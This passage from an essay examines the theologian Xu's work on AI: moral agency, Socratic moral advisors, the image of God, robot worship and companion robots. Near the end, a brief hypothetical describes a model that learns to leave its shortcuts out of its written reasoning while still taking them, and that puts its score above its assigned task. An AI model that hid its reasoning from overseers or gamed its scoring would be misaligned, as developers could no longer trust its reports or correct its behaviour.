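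*Constructing an AI Moral Agent* disagrees with the Vatican. It argues that deep-learning systems acquire stable dispositions during training, and that such a system would be a moral agent if it also had a motive to relieve suffering and counted itself as a cause of future events. On this view, current AI lacks the motive, but near-future AI may have it. The paper adds that denying AI's agency is a poor way to keep humans accountable, since people will treat these systems as agents anyway. That criticism largely doesn't apply to Xu, because he grants machines some agency and still holds people responsible. A machine that did act from a moral motive would be harder for him to address. It would meet Hardalupas's fourth condition, and he would have to rely mainly on its origin to call its agency partial.

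### Artificial moral advisors

Xu next considered machines that would give people moral advice. He gave a talk about them in Berkeley in July 2023, *Virtually Virtuous AI and Human Moral Life*, and developed it into an article, *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (2024). The idea of such advisors came out of a debate about moral enhancement. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had argued that technology now allows one person to do terrible harm, so people urgently need biomedical help to become morally better. Supporters of artificial moral advisors hope that advice will have longer-lasting effects than biomedical treatment.

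Blay Whitby defended machines that make moral judgments for people. Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a machine that would work from the user's own values, point out biases and recommend a course of action. Xu thinks the most viable design is Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers's "Socratic" advisor, which questions users and leaves the decision to them. It might ask whether they have noticed a contradiction in their reasoning, or warn them that they have slept too badly to decide anything important.

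To consider whether such a machine could be virtuous, Xu uses the account of virtue given by Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. For Aquinas, a virtue is a habit, a lasting disposition to act well that becomes second nature. It belongs to the rational soul, especially the intellect and the will, and directs a power of the soul towards a good end. People acquire some virtues through practice. God gives, or "infuses", others, above all faith, hope and charity, which direct a person towards God as life's ultimate goal.

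Xu concludes that a machine cannot have virtues of its own, because it has no mind or will for them to belong to and its purposes come from its designers and users. He also argues that infused virtues are immeasurable, whereas AI runs on measurable models. A machine can have only "delegated virtues", meaning that designers instruct it to serve the purposes of human virtue in certain situations. Schuurman (2023) had proposed a similar idea, "virtue-by-proxy", in the same journal. Xu notices that even Socratic questions are not neutral, because somebody has to decide which values are common before a machine can ask whether users know that something "is not a common value".

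The argument from measurement is the weakest part of Xu's case. Aquinas meant that no human rule sets the standard for faith, hope and charity, because God is the standard. Whether a computer can represent them in numbers is a separate question. Infused virtue is also a poor way of separating machines from people, since Aquinas thought that pagans could acquire real, if imperfect, virtues without it. Xu's case depends on the claim that machines cannot have minds, for which he cites Landgrebe and Smith, and philosophers who doubt that machines could ever be conscious or have free will.

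In 2024 he still expected a Socratic AI advisor to help people grow in virtue, as long as it did not decide for them. He was more sceptical in *Growth or Decline* (2025), where he argued that moral growth needs hope and patience, which come through God's grace, and that AI's efficiency conflicts with patience. He now saw the AI advisor as a tool for bringing together a "patient inquirer" who wants advice and a human advisor who is a "silent hearer".

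Deference to machines seems a bigger risk than efficiency. A quick answer can start months of thought, and Lara and Deckers hope that practice with their advisor will teach people to manage without it. But Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, considered whether people who take moral advice from machines might lose the skill of judging for themselves, and wanted advisors to inspire people rather than act as authorities.

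In his 2024 article Xu wrote that no artificial moral advisor yet existed, but people can now ask any chatbot a moral question. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) reports two studies with 695 Americans, in which more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from AI. This seemed to be mainly because they look for moral guidance from many sources, and to a lesser extent because they saw AI as having some moral authority. Many of them belong to the churches for which Xu writes. A general-purpose chatbot will often just tell them what it would do, which is closer to Savulescu and Maslen's design than to the Socratic one Xu preferred.

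## What does he say about AI and the image of God?

In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image, but the writer never explains what the image is. Xu (2026), in *The Imago Dei*, counts only two direct references to it in the whole Hebrew Bible. Theologians have had to work out what it means, and many have looked for a feature that sets people apart from other creatures. Their answers are open to challenge whenever something else turns out to have the same feature. After Darwin, most of the challenges came from animals. Now they come from machines, though the worry about machines is older than computers. In *Machine Man* (1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie described the human being as an automaton that needs no immaterial soul.

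### Four readings of the image

The substantive reading identifies the image with something people possess, usually reason or the soul. In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Marius Dorobantu, who studies theology and science in Amsterdam, thinks this reading has few defenders left, because biologists have found at least the beginnings of most human mental abilities in other animals. AI poses a further problem for it. Dorobantu had played Go competitively for much of his life, and he was shaken when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the best human players in 2016. He could not dismiss the win as arithmetic, because Go masters talk about beauty and harmony as well as calculation.

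On the functional reading, the image is the task God gave human beings of governing and looking after the earth on his behalf. A king in the ancient Near East was the image of a god in the same sense, because he ruled for that god. Dorobantu admits that a superintelligent machine might govern and look after the earth better, given what people have done to farm animals and the climate. He answers that efficient management can't replace the role that the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae gave people, which is to raise the world towards God as priests do.

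The relational reading places the image in people's relationships with God and one another, so machines that can hold a conversation pose an obvious problem for it. Xu cites Anne Foerst, who wrote in 1998 about a humanoid robot called Cog. She concluded that the image, understood as God's promise of relationship, does not make people different in kind from animals or machines, and she was willing to welcome robots into human communities. Dorobantu is more doubtful. He argues that people form deep relationships because they are mortal and need one another, whereas a machine with backup copies has little to lose. He also expected AI to run on cold calculation, which now looks wrong because chatbots learn from human writing and can sound as warm as people do. But his argument about vulnerability doesn't depend on how the machine talks.

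The eschatological reading defines the image of God by what God will make of people at the end of history. Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026), in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, prefer it because, as another of Dorobantu's essays argues, a machine could outsmart people at everything and still have no calling to fulfilment in Christ. No advance in engineering could refute this, but it also gives non-Christians no reason to believe it. Xu similarly finds that the eschatological reading often turns the image into an abstraction and explains little outside Christian settings.

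### The whole person

Xu thinks the four readings are compatible but that each leaves out part of the human being. A person, in his view, is body and soul together ("psychosomatic"), lives in a community now and is moving toward a future goal. His "holistic" reading takes this whole person to be the image of God.

Xu works hard to defend the substantive reading of the image, which most theologians have given up. Augustine placed the image in the rational mind, but he expected reason to work with faith and love in bringing a person to God. Thomas Aquinas thought angels were a better image of God than people because they have an intellectual nature without a body. But he also thought the upright human body, which can look up to heaven, shows the image in the soul "by way of a trace". Xu concludes that critics who accuse this tradition of despising the body have read it carelessly.

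He then answers two other objections. The first is that the substantive reading cuts people off from other animals. Xu replies that if the body counts as part of the image, people share something basic with animals, since in Genesis God forms both from the ground. The second is that the reading seems to make babies and people with impaired reason lesser images. Xu replies that the image has to do with a person's journey towards God, which doesn't require much power of reasoning.

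That reply also deals with clever machines. If the image depended on measured ability, a good chatbot would outrank a newborn child, but on Xu's account such ability doesn't matter in either case. But if communion with God is what counts, reason is only an aid to reaching it, and the substantive reading he set out to defend looks a lot like the relational one.

### The image of the human

In *The Digitalised Image of God*, Xu applies this reading to AI over five chapters. The first moves from the *imago Dei* to the *imago hominis*, the image of the human, which is his name for AI. Xu insists on a radical distinction between the two. In his view, AI is therefore not in the image of God, and a capable machine does not diminish human uniqueness.

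Being an image of humans doesn't by itself give AI a lower standing than people. Xu notes in passing that Genesis 5:3, which describes Adam's son Seth as Adam's image, uses the same Hebrew word as the phrase "image of God." Seth was as human as his father. So if AI has a lower standing, the reason has to be that people manufacture it or that it lacks something Seth had. Xu's remaining chapters are mostly about what it lacks.

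Amo Usanos and Farrugia report that Xu distinguishes three kinds of AI: weak AI, a powerful tool that performs some functions of the mind in limited domains; strong AI, which would match human intelligence in general; and superintelligence. He wrote mainly about "real-life AI", which in his scheme meant weak AI. Current general-purpose models do not fit that description well, because they work across most domains where people use words or code.

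### Why a robot cannot worship

The second chapter is on machine consciousness. The third, *The Worship of the Church and the AI-Powered Enactment of the Liturgy*, is on worship and, at 47 pages, is the longest in the book. Xu had connected the two subjects two years earlier in Christianity Today's *AI Can Preach and Sing. So Why Can’t It Worship God?* (2022), which begins with Mindar, a robot priest that gives a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra at the Kodaiji temple. (Xu puts the temple in Tokyo, but The Conversation's *AI won’t be replacing your priest, minister, rabbi or imam* correctly puts it in Kyoto.) He also mentions a Christian "AI musician" that finds patterns in songs and composes new ones from them.

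Xu first argues against the idea that engineers could reproduce consciousness by copying the brain. An artificial neural network simulates some of the brain's structure, but simulating something is different from reproducing it. He relies here on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who argued that minds need life and life needs metabolism, the interlocking chemical cycles that keep a body going. A computer can model metabolism but has none of its own. Xu also rejects the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that organisms are algorithms, siding with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Damasio accepts that living things use algorithms to run their genetic machinery, but says they are also made of tissues and organs that code can't replace.

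Xu then turns to worship, in which people direct their whole selves to God. The Catholic theologian Edward Kilmartin called the body the real symbol of the human spirit. Abraham Kuyper thought that kneeling both expresses what is already in the soul and deepens the soul's own act. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff pointed out that worshippers kneel only before God. Xu adds that a living body is not enough, because the Holy Spirit has to stir the worshipper's spirit. A robot can produce the sermon and the hymn, but it cannot turn to God as a person does. Since Xu thinks everyone who takes an active part in worship should be a worshipper, a robot cannot properly lead it either.

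The argument about metabolism is doubtful. A computer simulation of a storm makes nothing wet, but a computer that works out a sum gives a real answer. Philosophers still disagree about which of these consciousness is more like, and Boden assumes it is like the storm. Xu also has a problem with angels, who praise God constantly in the Bible and who, Aquinas thought, have no bodies. A Christian can therefore hardly claim that all worship requires a carbon-based body. Xu can still say that *human* worship requires one, and he usually words his conclusion that way. But then his case against the robot depends on its having no spirit for God to move, and the argument from biology adds little.

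For a church deciding what to buy, his rule about active participants is more useful. An organ doesn't need faith, because the organist and the congregation do the worshipping. A machine that suggests hymns or translates the sermon could be an instrument in the same sense, but a machine that preaches takes a worshipper's place. In his book, Xu argues that AI can "somehow" join in telling religious stories. He is stricter about virtual churches, where an avatar attends the service and takes the sacraments for its owner. Discussing them in his 2024 interview, he warned that digital tools cannot fully manage the communion of believers.

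### Moral status and companions

In the fourth chapter, "Shall We Blame or Commend AI?", Xu returns to his theory of partial moral agency and adds the question of moral status, which usually means whether anyone can wrong a thing. People can wrong a dog by hurting it, for example, even though it cannot commit a crime. In a 2024 article, Xu wrote that theologians can work out the moral status of smart machines by starting from human morality, without assuming that only human beings matter. But an animal's moral status depends mostly on its ability to suffer, which we can't establish by asking how closely it copies us. Xu's denial that machines could be conscious probably matters more to their moral status than his account of where they came from.

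In the last chapter, "Artificial Companion or Companionable AI?", Xu asks whether AI could join human communities as a companion in the way a person does. The title suggests he thinks a machine could be companionable, or good to have around, without anyone pretending it was a friend.

Xu (2025), *The Digitalized Image of God and Corrupted Human Nature*, an article for the journal ChinaSource, gives the example of ElliQ, a robot that starts conversations with elderly people. Some users are annoyed by how often it invites them to talk. Xu is more worried by Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey's argument that encouraging old people to treat a machine as a human companion deceives them and may infantilise them. He thinks this could also let relatives hand all their caring over to the machine. He quotes Shannon Vallor's warning that people who do so cut their ties to those they love and may lose part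 of themselves.

This argument is persuasive about a son who stops visiting, but it doesn't help a widow who has no son and has outlived her friends. Such robots are meant for people like her, and without ElliQ she may have no conversation at all. Xu would presumably say that her church or her neighbours owe her a visit. That is true, but someone still has to decide whether she should have the robot until they come.

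### A mirror of good and bad values

Xu uses ElliQ to support the broader claim that AI mirrors the people behind it. He starts from the common view that AI is not neutral, because values enter it through data, algorithms and design. He argues that AI, as a copy of human beings, reflects the values of its designers, providers, users and other stakeholders, and that it reflects vices as well as virtues.

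To explain how good and corruption can exist in one nature, Xu turns to Augustine, who saw corruption as a loss of order. Since order is good, only something that still has some good in it can be corrupted. Sin therefore disorders human nature without destroying the good God created in it, and people remain the image of God in a distorted form. For Xu, AI reflects the same mixture. ElliQ reflects people's wish to escape the burden of caring, and Facebook's news feed reflects political self-absorption. Its algorithms learn which posts users like and supply more of them. Xu blames both the algorithms and the users, whose choices supplied the data, for deepening division around the 2020 American election.

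The evidence on Facebook is weaker than he suggests. He cites a 2023 comment in *Nature* by David Garcia, which discusses an experiment on about 23,000 users during that election. Researchers cut the posts they saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in the users' political attitudes. The experiment lasted only three months, so it can't rule out slower effects. If anything, the result supports the part of Xu's argument that blames people rather than the feed.

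Pope Leo XIV took a similar view in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. Amo Usanos and Farrugia quote him as saying that technology takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. But they add that, unlike a mirror, a search engine or recommendation system shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, because it determines what looks relevant before they choose anything. Xu's Facebook example already includes this feedback loop, though his mirror metaphor leaves it out.

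Behaviour that nobody wanted is harder to explain with the mirror claim, and Xu's article doesn't discuss it. Suppose developers want a model to stop taking shortcuts in its work, but they accidentally apply the penalty to its written reasoning. The model might then learn to leave its shortcuts out of that reasoning and keep taking them. The developers wouldn't have wanted this, so the model would hardly be copying their values.

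Xu could reply that AI mirrors human nature, including traits its makers would rather not pass on. A model that prioritizes its score over its assigned task has its goods in the wrong order, which is what Augustine meant by corruption. People do the same when they teach to the test or manipulate their sales figures. The model was trained on a great deal of writing by such people, and people also designed its scoring.

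This fits rather well as a description. But a program that had learned from no human examples could still exploit a flaw in its scoring, so the behaviour doesn't require a human vice. The claim also risks becoming impossible to refute. If AI mirrors humanity both when it does what its makers want and when it does the opposite, an engineer cannot use the idea to predict anything. The idea is a better guide to the prejudices a model picks up from its data than to habits that arise in training.

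### Stories about God and other people

*The Imago Dei: A Holistic Account* came out on 10 February 2026, though several of Xu's biographies still list it as under contract. It has fewer than sixty pages of text. Xu begins from the belief that God created people in the divine image and leaves aside the debate about when in human evolution the image could have appeared.

Xu defines the image of God as a "signifier" and a "motivator". As a signifier, it points to stories between God and human beings and stories of people's ethical conduct towards others. As a motivator, it is something God created within people that disposes them to tell such stories, which they seem to do mainly by living them. Routledge's summary of his earlier book mentions only the signifier. The addition matters for AI because Xu needs to explain what a machine lacks when it takes part in a story about kindness, and on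 his new account it would lack the motivator.

This brings him back to something inside human beings that machines don't have. Amo Usanos and Farrugia object to the same approach in the work of Sara Lumbreras, who replaces reason with embodied experience as the mark of the image. They say she keeps the substantive model and changes only its content. The same could be said of Xu, though he might not mind, since he has defended that model.

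Xu also claims that atheists tell these stories in their own way, so the doctrine bears on everyone's daily life. This is easy to accept for ethical stories, since atheists look after their neighbours too. Telling people who deny God that they are taking part in a story with him is odder. Xu can answer that the doctrine is about what people are, whatever they believe. That rules out any suggestion that atheists are lesser images of God, but it won't persuade them that they are images at all.

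The two case studies follow what Xu calls science-engaged theology, which treats the sciences as a kind of experience that theologians can draw on. The first is neurotheology, the study of the brain in prayer and other religious experience. The works he cites include brain-imaging research on Carmelite nuns and on blood flow during meditative prayer. He thinks this field demonstrates a biological capacity to sense the divine. The scans can show that prayer involves the brain, which supports his view that the whole person prays, but they can't show that anyone is sensing God, because a sincere believer's brain would presumably be just as active if there were no God to sense.

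The other case study is empathic AI, meaning systems that respond to people's feelings. Xu wants such systems to increase human acts of empathy and never to replace them. Designers could test a system against this standard. A system that detects that an old man has gone quiet and prompts his daughter to ring him would pass, but one that chats to him in her place would fail.

### Reception and work in progress

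Neither book seems to have had a full review in an academic journal. Routledge's page for *The Digitalised Image of God* has four endorsements, all warm. Vallor praises the book for offering a clear path through the hype that blurs people and machines, and Neil Messer of Baylor University thinks Xu shows how an account of what AI is can inform ethics. The other two are from George Coghill, Xu's co-editor, and Jonas Kurlberg, an editor of a handbook to which Xu is contributing a chapter. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these four are poor evidence of how scholars have received this one.

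Amo Usanos and Farrugia are more critical of it. They borrow Xu's remark that the *imago hominis* should "fall heir to the eccentricity of the imago dei", where eccentricity probably means having one's centre outside oneself, in God. But they deny that the image in Genesis can be a mere "ontological tool", Xu's phrase, and want theologians to stop defining the image. They take the phrase to mean "mind or soul", whereas Xu meant that the *idea* of the image is a tool for thinking about people and AI. Their warning about definitions is fairer, since "signifier and motivator" is very unlike the poetry of Genesis. Still, theologians who refuse to define the image will struggle to explain why a machine lacks it.

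Xu's next two books on AI don't appear to be out yet. In the summer of 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology still listed the handbook he is editing with Coghill as a current project. Besides chapters on different religions, it will cover what AI means for particular Christian doctrines, theological approaches to AI ethics, and public issues. In a talk at Xu's 2022 conference on pastoral care, Coghill described a general AI agent as a long way off, if anyone could build one at all, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Artificial Intelligence in Christian Pastoral Care* (2022). A handbook on state-of-the-art AI will now have to cover much more general systems than Coghill had in mind then.

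The University of Cambridge likewise describes Xu's book on Christian virtue ethics, Confucian moral philosophy and AI as work in progress. His claim that AI mirrors people will be awkward in that book, because he attributes the vices in AI to the corruption of human nature, while Mou Zongsan, the Confucian he studied as a doctoral student, held that human nature is innately good. A Confucian who shares Mou's view could agree that AI reflects people and still reject Xu's explanation of its vices.
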